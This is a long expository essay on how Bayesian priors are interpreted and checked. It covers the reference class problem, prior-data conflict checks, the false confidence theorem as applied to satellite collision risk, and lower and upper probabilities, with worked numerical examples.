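One participant in the 2020 discussion proposed the example of a laboratory test for lead in drinking water. This is a favourable case because every water supply has a true lead level and there are many supplies. A chemist might consider the 10,000 or so suppliers in the country, whose levels might run from 0 to 25 parts per billion, and choose a prior that covers this range. A prior spread evenly from pure water to pure lead would be useless, since drinking water is never close to pure lead. But the chemist may be testing a town with ancient plumbing, or one that is ten years old and has no lead pipes. Another participant added more possibilities, including water from mines and factories, substances other than lead, and a single supplier at different times in the life of its equipment.

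To see how the choice of population affects the result, let θ be the lead level on a logarithmic scale, measured from a typical level in units of the measurement's standard error. The chemist takes one reading, y = 3, and wants to know whether θ is below 1, in which case nobody would need to act. The priors in the table are invented and differ only in their spread.

| Population | Prior | Posterior | Probability that θ is below 1 |
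|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | N(0, 9) | N(2.7, 0.9) | 0.04 |
| Suppliers with old pipes | N(0, 1) | N(1.5, 0.5) | 0.24 |
| This supplier over the years | N(0, 0.25) | N(0.6, 0.2) | 0.81 |

This supplier belongs to all three populations, and all three answers are correct. Of all suppliers with a reading of 3, 4 per cent have a true level below 1. The figure is 24 per cent for suppliers with that reading and old pipes, and 81 per cent for the occasions on which this supplier gives that reading. Suppliers with old pipes would probably also have a higher average. If their average were 1, the 24 per cent would fall to 8 per cent.

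Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek says in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises whenever we can classify something in several ways and its probability depends on which classification we use.

Choosing the narrowest population would take the most information into account, but narrow populations have few members, and the narrowest of all, this supplier today, has a single value of θ. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) describes a prior as a way of creating the imagined repetitions that are most relevant to the data in hand. If no prior seems sensible, one can instead ask for a procedure that is reliable whatever the prior, as Neyman did in 1934. This is the same as asking for reliability under every prior that, like the narrowest population, puts all its weight on one plausible value of θ. The usual confidence interval, 3 ± 1.96, meets this requirement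 without a choice of population, but it gives no probability that θ is below 1.

The choice matters only when the data are weak. If the chemist took 100 readings and they averaged 3, the posterior mean would be between 2.88 and 3.00 for all three priors, and the probability that θ is below 1 would be practically zero. Gelman, in *What is a prior distribution?*, gives a more extreme example, in which a person steps on a scale accurate to about 0.1 kg. A normal prior for their weight with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10,000 kg describes a population in which half the people have negative weights, but it shifts the estimate from a reading of 80 kg by only about eight millionths of a gram.

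### Judging a procedure and analysing a data set

Another participant in the 2020 discussion objected that researchers choose what to study for reasons, not at random, so it is hard to see why the frequency properties of their choices should matter. The same person thought that a prior based on every problem to which a model applies would be a lazy choice for any one of them, because researchers know what they are measuring and in what units, and can do better.

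Gelman agreed that it would make no sense to choose the prior for a particular problem in this way, but said the idea is useful for understanding a general procedure, such as a textbook method that thousands of people will apply. Gelman is therefore a frequentist when studying the properties of a procedure and a Bayesian when analysing data. This division is sensible, but it means that the true prior does not justify the 0.24 or the 0.04 for this particular supplier. One participant asked whether Gelman was using the story about repetitions for anything in practice.

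Researchers do not choose at random, but this does not matter for judging a procedure. If the lead levels in 10,000 tests are distributed as the prior states, about 9,500 of the 95 per cent posterior intervals will contain the true level, whatever order the tests come in and whoever picked them. The reasons for testing do matter if they are connected with θ. If a laboratory mostly tests water after residents complain, the levels in its samples will be higher than those in the country as a whole. By Gelman's definition the prior should then describe the water the laboratory tests, so a careful survey of all suppliers would give the wrong prior.

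A procedure can also be right on average and wrong for an identifiable group. Suppose the laboratory uses the prior N(0, 9), which is correct for suppliers as a whole. After a reading of 3, its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.84 to 4.56. The interval contains the true level for 95 per cent of all suppliers with that reading, but for only 82 per cent of those with old pipes.

With enough cases, people can find and correct such errors. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that the problem is easier to reduce when statistical and machine-learning methods predict many individual probabilities at once, although these methods cannot solve it for an individual case. In the lead example, suppose two laboratories disagree about 1,000 suppliers with old pipes and readings of 3. One gives each supplier a probability of 0.04 that its level is below 1, and the other gives 0.24. More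 precise tests would find about 40 levels below 1 if the first laboratory is right and about 240 if the second is. For a single supplier, a precise test would show only whether the level is below 1, and either result is possible under both probabilities.

### Does the epistemic reading escape?

A person who reads the prior as a degree of belief seems to need no population, because a degree of belief about one supplier is not a frequency. Gelman and Robert rely on this for Hubble's constant, and Fowlie does so for the constants of particle physics. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller similarly argues that doctors should treat probabilities for individual patients as degrees of belief, because this avoids some important problems.

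Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller has misidentified the problem, which is deciding which considerations should count in the individual case. Changing the interpretation of probability does not solve that problem. Hájek argues more generally that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations each have versions with their own reference class problem.

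In the lead example, a person who knows only that the water comes from some supplier should believe to degree 0.04 that θ is below 1, and a person who also knows about the old pipes should believe it to degree 0.24. One commenter on Gelman's post about priors argued that someone who has both pieces of information may condition on either the first alone or both. On this view, the choice is a matter of convenience. In the same discussion, the astronomer Bill Jefferys thought that people should use any reliable information that would materially change the result.

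Jefferys seems to be right, since it would be hard to defend a doctor who ignored a relevant test result for convenience. But people who read the prior as a process can follow the rule just as well, since the situations in Hennig's imagined process are all based on the same information, here including the old pipes. As long as each piece of information only narrows the population, the two readings lead to the same prior.

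The rule is less helpful when a supplier belongs to two groups with different frequencies. Suppose that this supplier has old pipes and also adds a chemical that slows corrosion. In surveys, 24 per cent of suppliers with old pipes and a reading of 3 are below 1, compared with 70 per cent of suppliers that add the chemical. Nobody has surveyed suppliers with old pipes that also add the chemical, and the two percentages do not determine the figure for that group. Somebody who wants a frequency therefore has to imagine the missing population. If the probability is a degree of belief instead, the probability axioms permit any number between 0 and 1. A strict subjectivist can accept this, since no opinion is required to be correct, but gets no advice on which opinion to hold. A Bayesian who thinks that the evidence determines the probability needs a rule for combining the surveys, and so faces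 the full reference class problem.

The two readings differ for constants of nature, where there are no surveys of universes to draw on. Someone who reads the prior as belief doesn't have to choose a population of universes, but still has to choose the scale on which to spread that belief. In Fowlie's comparison of two models for the mass of the Z boson, the factor of 10³² came from a prior that is even on a logarithmic scale for μ. The result changes if the prior is instead even over μ², from 0 to the very large Λ² of the second model. The squared mass is μ² in the first model and Λ² − μ² in the second, so it is now spread evenly over the same range in both. Both models then give the observed mass the same probability density, and the factor is 1. Physicists may have good reasons to prefer the logarithmic scale, but under either reading those reasons have to come from physics.

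## Can a model of parameter generation be checked against data?

A prior based on physical reasoning can be wrong, and Hennig favors the process reading partly because it allows for this. If a prior describes how parameter values arise, it implies what data to expect, and very different data count against it. Gelman and Hennig think a prior that states somebody's belief cannot be refuted in this way.

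The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because under either reading a prior and a sampling model together imply a distribution for the data, and anyone can compare that distribution with the observed data, as with the ten tails in a row from the unknown coin. The readings differ in what a failed comparison refutes, but this difference matters only if such comparisons often reveal a false prior.

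### Box's check

The statistician George Box thought that science needs one kind of inference for estimating parameters and another for criticising models. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, assigned the first to Bayes' theorem and the second to significance tests. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a prior p(θ) and a sampling model p(y | θ).
2. Calculate the prior predictive distribution, p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ. This is the distribution of data that results from drawing a parameter from the prior and then data from the sampling model.
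3. Collect the data and find their probability under this distribution.
4. Add up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more probable than the observed one. The total is a p-value, and a small one means that such data would be unusual if the prior and the sampling model were both right.

Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, illustrates this with ten trials, each with an unknown chance θ of success, and a Beta(4, 16) prior on θ, which has a mean of 0.2. The most probable results are one success (0.26) and two successes (0.24). Three successes have probability 0.17 and a p-value of 0.49, so they give no reason to doubt the model. Eight successes would have a p-value of 0.001.

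The posterior would not reveal the problem. After eight successes it is Beta(12, 18), with a mean of 0.4. Someone who started with Beta(8, 12) and saw four successes in ten trials would have the same posterior and no reason to be surprised.

Box's interpretation of a model is close to Hennig's proposal. For Box, a model expresses current belief about the data, and a physical simulation would approximately reproduce that belief by drawing θ at random from the prior and then drawing data from the sampling model. The belief and the imagined process therefore make approximately the same predictions, so checking those predictions against data tests both.

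### Which assumption failed?

For the training course, in units of 5 points, the prior is N(0, 1) and the study's error has a standard deviation of 1. The prior predictive distribution is N(0, 2), because the two variances add. If the study estimates an effect of 25 points (y = 5), the estimate is 3.5 standard deviations from zero, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.0004. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, recommends translating p-values into coin tosses, and this one is about as surprising as eleven heads in a row from a fair coin. Rovetta also stresses that a p-value concerns all the assumptions together, so deciding which to give up takes knowledge of the subject.

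This model can be revised in at least two ways. The effects of courses may vary more than the prior implies, with a standard deviation of 3. Or the prior may be right and the study less precise than reported, with a standard error of 3. Either change makes the prior predictive distribution N(0, 10) and raises the p-value to 0.11, so the estimate fits both revised models equally well. But the posterior mean is 22.5 points under the first revision and 2.5 under the second.

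Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, separate the two kinds of failure. The sampling model fails if the data are surprising for every value of θ. A prior-data conflict exists if the data are unsurprising for some values of θ, but the prior gives those values little or no probability. They recommend checking the sampling model first, because a conflict with the prior means little if the sampling model is wrong.

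To make this possible, they split the data into two parts. One is a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about θ. The other is the remaining details. They prove that, given the summary, the probabilities of these details do not depend on the prior. The details can therefore test only the sampling model, and the prior has to be tested with the summary. For a series of coin tosses, the summary is the number of heads and the details are their order, so a test that counts unbroken runs can reject independence without using a prior.

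Suppose four studies of the same course give estimates that average 25 points. If the estimates are 21, 23, 25.5 and 30.5, they differ about as much as we would expect from an error of 5 points, so the sampling model passes this check. Comparing the average with the prior then gives a p-value of about 8 in a million, which counts against the prior. If the estimates are −15, 5, 40 and 70, they differ far more than an error of 5 points would lead us to expect, and the sampling model fails. A single estimate doesn't allow this check, because it has no spread to compare with the expected error. Even four estimates that agree don't show that the sampling model is right, because all four studies may share a fault. If the trainees had practised on the test questions in every study, the estimates would agree and we would wrongly blame the prior.

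A conflict can also be harmless. If 100 studies average 25 points, the p-value is even smaller, but the posterior mean is 24.75 points because the prior has almost no influence. Evans and Moshonov therefore ask separately whether a conflict exists and whether it affects the conclusions. They recommend looking for conflicts even when the prior expresses an investigator's sincere beliefs. The investigator may decide to keep the prior, but other people who use the results will want to know about the conflict.

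### Drawing new data from the posterior

In *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (1996), Gelman, Meng and Stern built on work by Rubin to develop a different check. It draws θ from the posterior instead of the prior, generates a new data set from each draw, and compares some feature of the new data sets with the same feature of the real data. The posterior predictive p-value is the proportion of new data sets in which the feature is at least as extreme as in the real data. Gelman's study of American voting used a graphical version of this check.

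When y = 5 for the training course, the posterior is N(2.5, 0.5), so new estimates follow N(2.5, 1.5). About 2 per cent of them are 5 or more, or 4 per cent if we count equally large deviations in both directions. The prior predictive p-value was 0.0004. The posterior check is much less sensitive because the posterior mean has already moved halfway towards the observation.

Gelman published an email exchange about this as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. Greenland, an epidemiologist, wants p-values to be uniformly distributed when the model is true, so that values below 0.05 occur 5 per cent of the time. Posterior predictive p-values generally aren't uniform, which Greenland attributes to using the data twice, once to find the posterior and again for the comparison. In the training course example, the two-sided posterior p-value falls below 0.05 in only 0.07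 per cent of studies if the model is true. If the effects have a standard deviation of 3, it falls below 0.05 in 13 per cent of studies, compared with 38 per cent for the prior check.

Gelman replies that a posterior predictive p-value is a probability about new data and does not need to be uniformly distributed. In almost every problem Gelman works on, the model is known to be false from the start, so Gelman sees no point in a test that rejects true models 5 per cent of the time. The aim is to find out how the model fits badly. Gelman also denies that the data are used twice in any meaningful sense, since the p-value is a probability conditional on the data.

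Gelman and Greenland disagree most clearly about observations far from what the prior predicts. Suppose the prior is N(0, 100²), the measurement error has standard deviation 1, and the observation is 500, five standard deviations from the prior prediction. The prior check gives a p-value of about 6 in 10 million, while the posterior check gives 0.49, because the posterior is centred almost exactly on 500. Gelman is content with this posterior, since it will predict further measurements of the same quantity well. Greenland suspects a coding error or fraud and asks, "why would one want to use inferences contaminated by a discredited prior?"

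Gelman points out that much of this disagreement comes from the kind of repetition each side has in mind. For training courses, repetition could mean another study of the same course, a study of a new course from the same population, or a study of a new course from a new population. Suppose that half of all courses do nothing and the other half raise scores by 15 points, but the analyst assumes that effects follow a normal distribution. If each course has many studies, the analyst will estimate its effect well and predict its next study accurately. Predictions for new courses will be wrong, because the model will often predict effects near 7 points, which no real course has.

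Gelman's check is reasonable for someone who wants to know the effect of this course. Someone who claims that the prior describes how effects arise has to predict new courses, so for that claim Greenland is right to insist on a check that draws new parameters. Gelman agrees that looking at both checks is a good idea but declines to say that people should do it, and the exchange ends without agreement.

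### How much one parameter value can show

Suppose an analyst uses the prior N(0, 1), in units of 5 points, but the effects of courses really vary with a standard deviation of 3 units. The analyst has one study of one course and rejects the model if the prior predictive p-value is below 0.05, which happens when the estimate is more than 13.9 points from zero. Real estimates have a standard deviation of √10 units, or 15.8 points, so 38 per cent of them lead to rejection. The check misses the threefold error in the prior standard deviation about three times in five.

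More data on the same course would not help much. Evans and Moshonov show that, for this model, the p-value approaches the one we would get by comparing the true θ directly with the prior as the data increase. So even with enough studies to determine the effect exactly, the check would detect the error only if the course's effect were more than 9.8 points in either direction, which has probability 0.51.

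Hennig concedes that the effective sample size for checking the prior is "smaller than one", because in a standard Bayesian analysis a single parameter value generated all the data, and nobody observes even that value precisely. Hennig calls this the "Achilles heel" of reading the prior as a model of how parameters are generated. In the example, the check would have a power of 0.51 if the one parameter value were observed exactly, and the study's error reduces it to 0.38.

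More parameter values make the same error easier to detect. The table shows the probability of detecting it when there are several independent courses, each with one study, and the analyst tests at the 5 per cent level whether the estimates are too spread out.

| Number of courses | Probability of detecting the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.96 |
| 20 | more than 0.99 |

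These figures assume that the analyst knows the size of the studies' errors and that the mistake in the prior is large. If the real standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1, even a check on 20 courses detects the difference only half the time. Checking the shape of the distribution, or whether the effects are independent, is harder still. Hennig notes that the eight trials in the homeopathy meta-analysis were too few for any reasonable check of that kind.

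A prior that is too wide is even harder to detect with one course. If the prior has a standard deviation of 3 and the real effects have one of 1, the p-value from a single study is below 0.05 about once in 100,000 studies. With 20 courses, a check that also looks for too little variation almost always detects the mistake. As the prior gets wider, the p-value for any single observation approaches 1, so a prior that allows almost anything passes every check based on one observation.

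The data are therefore good at testing a prior when there are many parameters, as with the batters and the clinical trials, but in those cases empirical Bayes could have estimated the prior anyway. With one parameter, the data are likely to reveal a bad prior only if it is far too narrow or badly misplaced.

### Checking a prior against what people know

The remaining checks mostly use knowledge from outside the study. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, suggest asking whether a prior could generate the type of data we expect to see. The analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, and looks for results that make no sense. *Principled Bayesian Workflow* describes this as a cycle in which each surprise leads the analyst either to change the model or to draw on knowledge they had not yet considered.

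For example, statisticians often give an unknown standard deviation a half-Cauchy prior, which has a very long tail. A little more than 1 per cent of its values are more than 50 times its scale. If this prior, with a scale of 5 points, described how much the effects of training courses vary, about one population in 80 would have effects with a standard deviation of more than 250 points. We can see without data that this is a poor description of training courses. The prior may still be useful if the data are informative enough for the tail not to matter, which is why Gelman and colleagues say that we can often understand a prior only together with the likelihood.

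Simulation can also expose a mistake in the sampling model. The blog post *Against Arianism 3* (2019) discusses a textbook model of an experiment in which people with different levels of drunkenness pumped up a balloon that could burst. The priors implied implausible numbers of pumps, so a researcher narrowed them until the average was a sensible 10. The conclusions barely changed, which seemed odd. A closer look showed that the model did not describe how the data arose, because it ignored the possibility of the balloon popping.

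Outside knowledge can outweigh the data, as in another example from Gelman and colleagues. A 2007 paper reported that the most attractive parents in a survey were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a uniform prior, the probability that attractive parents really have more daughters is 99.2 per cent. But the proportion of girls among births is stable at about 48.5 per cent, and known differences between groups are usually half a percentage point or less. Gelman and colleagues suggest a prior for the difference with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which reduces the estimate to 0.007 points.

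A prior predictive check would favour the wrong prior here. Under the informed prior, the observed difference has a p-value of about 0.015, so a check at the 5 per cent level rejects that prior. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 50 points, which is nearly uniform over the plausible range, passes with a p-value of 0.87. The informed prior more likely fails because the paper picked out a striking comparison, and the sampling model doesn't account for that selection, than because the prior is wrong, but a reader needs to know something about births to see this.

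An analyst who cannot decide between priors can report how much the conclusions depend on them, and Hennig considers such sensitivity analysis desirable. The data may not help the analyst decide. For the training course with an estimate of 10 points, the prior predictive p-values are 0.06 for the critic's prior, 0.16 for the original prior and 1 for the enthusiast's. A check at the 5 per cent level therefore rejects none of them, although they lead to considerably different conclusions. The analyst most needs to test the prior when the data are weak, but the test is then less likely to reject a bad prior.

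An accurate estimate is not evidence that parameters are generated according to the prior, because many priors lead to nearly the same posterior. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, raising a prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 makes the data about ten times less probable but barely changes the posterior.

### Whether the advantage over belief survives

The process reading has little of its claimed advantage in problems with one parameter. Box's check gives the same p-value whether the prior describes a process or a belief, and Hennig accepts that someone with an epistemic prior may want to know whether the data are compatible with it. Gelman and Hennig also report Dawid's suggestion that Bayesians whose predictions are badly calibrated might do well to adjust their future priors, even if this violates coherence. Hennig would respond to such a failure in much the same way.

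A prior for the effects of training courses, read as a model of how those effects are generated, still makes a claim about other courses. Evaluations of those courses could refute it even if the study at hand never could. This is an advantage over a prior read only as a report of belief, but it comes from the claim about other courses, not from checking the prior against the study's own data.

A process prior is therefore easier to test than a reasoned belief only when there are other cases to examine. Someone who evaluated 20 more training courses would very likely find a threefold error in the prior. The constants of nature have no further values to collect, so a process prior for them is no easier to test.

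## Should uncertainty about parameters be expressed by something other than ordinary probability?

When nobody can collect further values of a parameter, an analyst who needs a prior must choose a distribution that data are unlikely to correct. Some statisticians and risk analysts think the analyst should not use a distribution at all. They reserve ordinary probability for things that vary and want a different calculus for ignorance.

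### Adding two unknown numbers

The risk analyst Scott Ferson put the complaint as a question in an email discussion of a talk, *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Kaizer, 2020). If we know only the lowest and highest possible values of two quantities, A and B, what do we know about their sum?

Suppose we know only that two quantities each lie between 0 and 1. Ferson estimates that about half of today's risk analysts would follow Laplace and give each a uniform distribution, treating the two as independent. Their sum then has a triangular distribution peaking at 1. It lies between 0.5 and 1.5 with probability 0.75 and exceeds 1.9 with probability 0.005. But we know only that the sum lies between 0 and 2. With ten such quantities the discrepancy is larger. The same method puts their sum between 3 and 7 with probability of about 0.97, although we still know only that each lies between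 0 and 1. If they were ten loads on a beam, an engineer might build for a total of 7 when it could be 10.

Much of this apparent knowledge comes from assuming independence. If A and B were always equal, the probability of a sum above 1.9 would be 0.05, ten times as high as under independence. If B were always 1 − A, the sum would always be 1. Ferson argues that not knowing how A and B depend on each other does not justify assuming that they are independent.

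Interval arithmetic adds the two lower ends and the two upper ends, and the result, 0 to 2, is right however A and B are related. But an interval rules out every value beyond its ends, so if A can be 1.2, the answer is wrong. Interval arithmetic also can't express the belief that a sum near 2 is much less likely than a sum near 1. A subjective Bayesian would add that nobody has to use uniform distributions, which suit only people who would bet according to them.

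### Satellites that look safer when tracking gets worse

Satellite operators face a similar problem when another object is about to pass close to a satellite. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines the standard calculation of the collision risk. Tracking data give an estimate of where the object will pass relative to the satellite. The calculation treats the true position as normally distributed around this estimate, and this distribution is the posterior from a flat prior. The probability of collision is the share of the distribution within a distance R of the satellite, where R is the combined radius of the two objects.

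Take R = 10 metres and an estimated miss distance of 50 metres. The table shows how the answer depends on the tracking error.

| Standard deviation of the error in each direction | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.00001 |
| 35 m | 0.015 |
| 200 m | 0.0012 |
| 1,600 m | 0.00002 |

With accurate tracking, the objects will almost certainly miss. As the tracking error grows, the probability of a collision rises to about 1 in 70, then falls, because the possible positions spread over an ever larger area and the same small disc covers a smaller share of it. Engineers call this probability dilution. Taken at face value, it means that tracking a satellite less accurately could make it safer.

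Dilution also limits how high the calculated collision probability can be, whatever the data. If the error is ten times R, even an estimate that points to a direct hit gives a probability of at least 99.5 per cent that the satellite is safe. Ratios above ten are normal, because errors usually run to hundreds of metres and satellites are only metres across. Operators know that these collision probabilities come out low, and a NASA group treated anything above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold flags about 91 per cent of head-on collisions when the error is ten times R and 65 per cent when it is twenty times R. Above about 34 times R it flags none, because no estimate can give a collision probability above the threshold.

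The same mathematics makes sense when the path is random. Suppose two satellites are certain to collide, and the operator can only fire a thruster that pushes one of them in a random direction with random force. A more variable push then lowers the risk of collision. Balch and colleagues conclude that the mistake is treating a poor estimate of a fixed path as if the path were variable.

*Space Oddity?* (Elkantassi and Davison, 2021) presents this as less of a paradox. Whether the objects will collide is already settled, so the true probability is 0 or 1, and the computed number is an estimate that approaches one of these as the data improve. Elkantassi and Davison agree that the estimate is usually too low, because noise tends to push the estimated position outwards, just as it inflated the sum of squares in Stein's example. They point out that a flat prior over an infinite plane amounts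 to a belief that the second object will pass infinitely far away.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that a better prior would not cure the problem. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution over θ, as long as the distribution has a density whose height is finite for practically all data. Choose any true value θ, and any numbers α and p between 0 and 1. Then there is a set A of parameter values that does not contain θ, but for which

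P(the method gives A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ p,

where P is the chance over repeated data sets generated with that θ. In other words, there is always some false proposition that the method will almost always make nearly certain.

This follows because a bounded density puts little probability on a small enough neighbourhood of θ. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1, so the false claim that θ lies outside this neighbourhood gets nearly all the probability.

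For the training course with the N(0, 1) prior, in units of 5 points, the posterior density never exceeds 0.113 per point, so the posterior probability of an interval 0.44 points wide is never more than 0.05. If the true effect is 5 points, the proposition "the effect is not between 4.78 and 5.22 points" is false, yet its posterior probability is at least 0.95 whatever the study finds.

The theorem looks harmless here, because nobody wanted to know whether the effect lay in that narrow interval. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, stress that the existence of such sets is not by itself a cause for concern, and look for cases in which the sets matter. The worst cases involve a non-linear function of several parameters. In one example, two quantities have true means of 0.1 and 0.01, and the quantity of interest is their ratio, which is 10. With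 100 observations of each and an error standard deviation of 1, more than 80 per cent of data sets give a posterior probability below 5 per cent that the ratio is between 6 and 14.

Martin (2024) gives a partial answer in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, identifying the vulnerable hypotheses as, roughly, the complements of convex sets. The hypothesis that the satellites will collide corresponds to a disc, which is convex, so the hypothesis that they will not collide, which operators most want to be true, is vulnerable.

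Another limit of the theorem is that it fixes the true value first and then picks a proposition to suit it. Suppose the effects of training courses really vary as the prior states. About 2 per cent of courses then have effects between 4.78 and 5.22 points. The awkward proposition is true of the other 98 per cent, so a posterior that always gives it at least 95 per cent probability is not misleading on average. This also follows from the average-coverage theorem, and Martin's side accepts it. According to *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. Balch and colleagues also allow that a posterior from an aleatory prior may be aleatory. They object to priors that describe no actual distribution. Imagining a process that generates the parameters does not answer this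 objection, because the average result then holds only within the imagined collection.

### Lower and upper probabilities

In a 2025 review, *Possibilistic inferential models*, Martin proposes replacing the posterior with a pair of numbers for each hypothesis, a lower and an upper probability. The construction has three steps:

1. For each θ, divide the likelihood of the observed data by the highest likelihood that any parameter value gives them. This ranks the values by how well they fit.
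2. Calculate the chance, if θ were true, of data that fit θ as badly as the observed data or worse. Call this number π(θ). It is a p-value, and it equals 1 at the best-fitting value.
3. The upper probability of a hypothesis is the largest π(θ) among the values it allows. Its lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of its negation.

Suppose the training course has an estimated effect of 10 points with a standard error of 5, and we use no prior. Then π is 1 at 10 points, 0.32 at 5 points and 0.046 at 0. The hypothesis that the course raises scores has an upper probability of 1 and a lower probability of 0.954. The hypothesis that the effect lies outside the interval from 4.78 to 5.22 points has a lower probability of only 0.66, because values in that interval fit the data fairly well. The width of the interval hardly matters, because the calculation uses the maximum of π over the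 interval, whereas ordinary probability uses a sum.

The resulting guarantee, which Martin calls validity, is that the lower probability of a false hypothesis exceeds 1 − α in at most a proportion α of data sets. This holds because a false hypothesis leaves out the true θ, so its lower probability is at most 1 − π(θ). Since π(θ) is a p-value at the true θ, it falls below α in at most a proportion α of data sets. The argument covers all false hypotheses at once, including any chosen after seeing the data.

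For the satellite, the method gives a collision a lower probability of 0 in all four rows of the table, because the estimate is a miss. The upper probability is 0.0003 with a tracking error of 10 metres, 0.52 with 35 metres, 0.98 with 200 metres, and practically 1 with 1,600 metres. Poorer data widen the range, so the operator is told that the tracking can't exclude a collision, not that the satellite is safe.

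Martin also answers the Dutch book argument, which assumes that each person has one fair price for each bet. Here the lower probability is the highest price at which a person will buy a bet, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they will sell it. Between the two prices they decline to trade, and no set of bets can guarantee them a loss.

### What the guarantee costs

A method that always gives a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 is valid but uninformative, so it matters how much precision we lose by guaranteeing validity. With a lot of data and few parameters, the loss is small, and Martin's regions for θ are about as narrow as the best standard ones.

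The drawback is greater when we ask about one of several parameters. Suppose the study also measures the course's effect on attendance. If we calculate π for both effects together and then take the maximum over the effect on attendance, the upper probability that the course does not raise scores rises from 0.046 to 0.135, although the evidence about scores is the same. Martin can recover 0.046 by ranking values of the score effect from the start, but then each question needs its own construction, much as each needed its own matching prior. Martin acknowledges that the usual version of this repair loses efficiency when there are many other parameters, as in Stein's example and the weighing example of Neyman and Scott.

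The construction in the review also assumes that we know nothing about θ beforehand, which Martin admits is rare. We know, for instance, that training courses don't raise scores by 500 points. Martin is developing versions that accept partial prior information.

A related, older approach is the theory of belief functions, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. In this theory, evidence can support a claim to degree 0.3 and its negation to degree 0.2, leaving the remaining 0.5 uncommitted. Balch and colleagues use it to reinterpret an ordinary 95 per cent confidence region by giving a belief of 0.95 to any claim that is true throughout the region and 0 to all other claims. Reid remarks that such theories have not had a broad impact on statistical practice, perhaps because their conclusions are harder to explain.

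A confidence distribution combines the confidence limits for one quantity at all levels into a curve that looks like a posterior. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, apply it to a simplified satellite problem with R = 2, a tracking error of 2.5 and an estimated distance of 5. The flat-prior posterior gives a collision probability of about 0.05, while the confidence distribution gives a collision confidence of 0.22. For a pair that barely collides, the confidence distribution wrongly assigns more than 95 per cent confidence to a miss in only about 5 per cent of repeated data sets.

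However, 0.135 of that 0.22 is assigned to a distance of exactly zero, which nobody would accept as a probability. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) defends this point mass, arguing that it prevents dilution. Balch and colleagues object to the general idea that coverage alone is enough. If people treat a confidence distribution as an ordinary distribution and use it to assess arbitrary propositions, the false confidence theorem also applies to it.

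### Deciding with a range

An operator must decide whether to move the satellite, and a probability range from 0 to 0.98 does not determine the choice. Standard decision theory, which goes back to Ramsey and Savage, multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the lowest total, so it requires a single probability for each outcome. Martin instead minimises the *upper* expected loss, which for the satellite means using the upper probability.

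Suppose a manoeuvre costs 1 unit and always prevents a collision, a collision costs 10,000 units, R is 10 metres and the tracking error is 200 metres. Someone who uses the flat-prior probability moves the satellite whenever the estimated miss distance is below about 450 metres. Someone who uses the upper probability moves it whenever the estimate is below about 870 metres.

Suppose that the true positions of passing objects are spread evenly over the area, as the flat prior states. For each real collision course, the first operator makes about 2,000 manoeuvres and fails to avoid the collision 8 per cent of the time, at a total cost of about 2,800 units. The second makes about 7,500 manoeuvres and almost never fails, at a cost of about 7,500 units. The first operator's method, which has false confidence, therefore costs much less on average.

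The second operator's protection does not depend on how the objects are spread. If most of them pass within about 100 metres, for instance because their true positions have a standard deviation of 50 metres in each direction, then an encounter with a computed collision probability of 0.0012 has an actual probability of about 0.02. So the dispute is partly about what we know about passing objects, and these form a population we can study. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 76,225 NASA records of close encounters to compare ways of measuring the risk. Data like these could also show whether a flat prior is a fair description of passing objects, as the other drivers' claims did for the insurer.

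I find the case for lower and upper probabilities strongest when there is no population of parameters from which to estimate a prior and an error would do serious harm. When there is such a population, estimating its distribution seems better than refusing to use one.

### One calculus in two layers

A milder policy keeps ordinary probability for both kinds of uncertainty and labels which is which. Ferson acknowledges that even die-hard Bayesians distinguish the two but says they want to model both with probability distributions. Risk analysts often do this with a two-stage simulation, also called two-dimensional Monte Carlo. An outer loop draws a value for each unknown parameter. With those values, an inner loop simulates the variable process many times and records how often an accident occurs. The output is a spread of accident frequencies.

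Suppose a plant has two pumps of the same type, and an accident happens if both fail when needed. The engineers think that pumps of this type have a failure chance of either 0.01 or 0.1, and consider the two values equally likely. The inner loop gives accident frequencies of 0.0001 and 0.01 respectively, which average about 0.005. An engineer who averaged the failure chances first, to 0.055, and then squared the result would get 0.003, which is too low because both pumps have the same failure chance, whichever it is. Keeping the layers apart also shows that the plant is either fairly safe or a hundred times worse, and that testing some pumps would reveal which.

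Ferson still objects to the outer loop. If the engineers know only that the chance lies between 0.01 and 0.1, they have no basis for treating all values in that range as equally likely, and the simulation mixes their guess with genuine variation. The alternative is to keep probability in the inner loop and use an interval in the outer one, which gives an accident probability between 0.0001 and 0.01.

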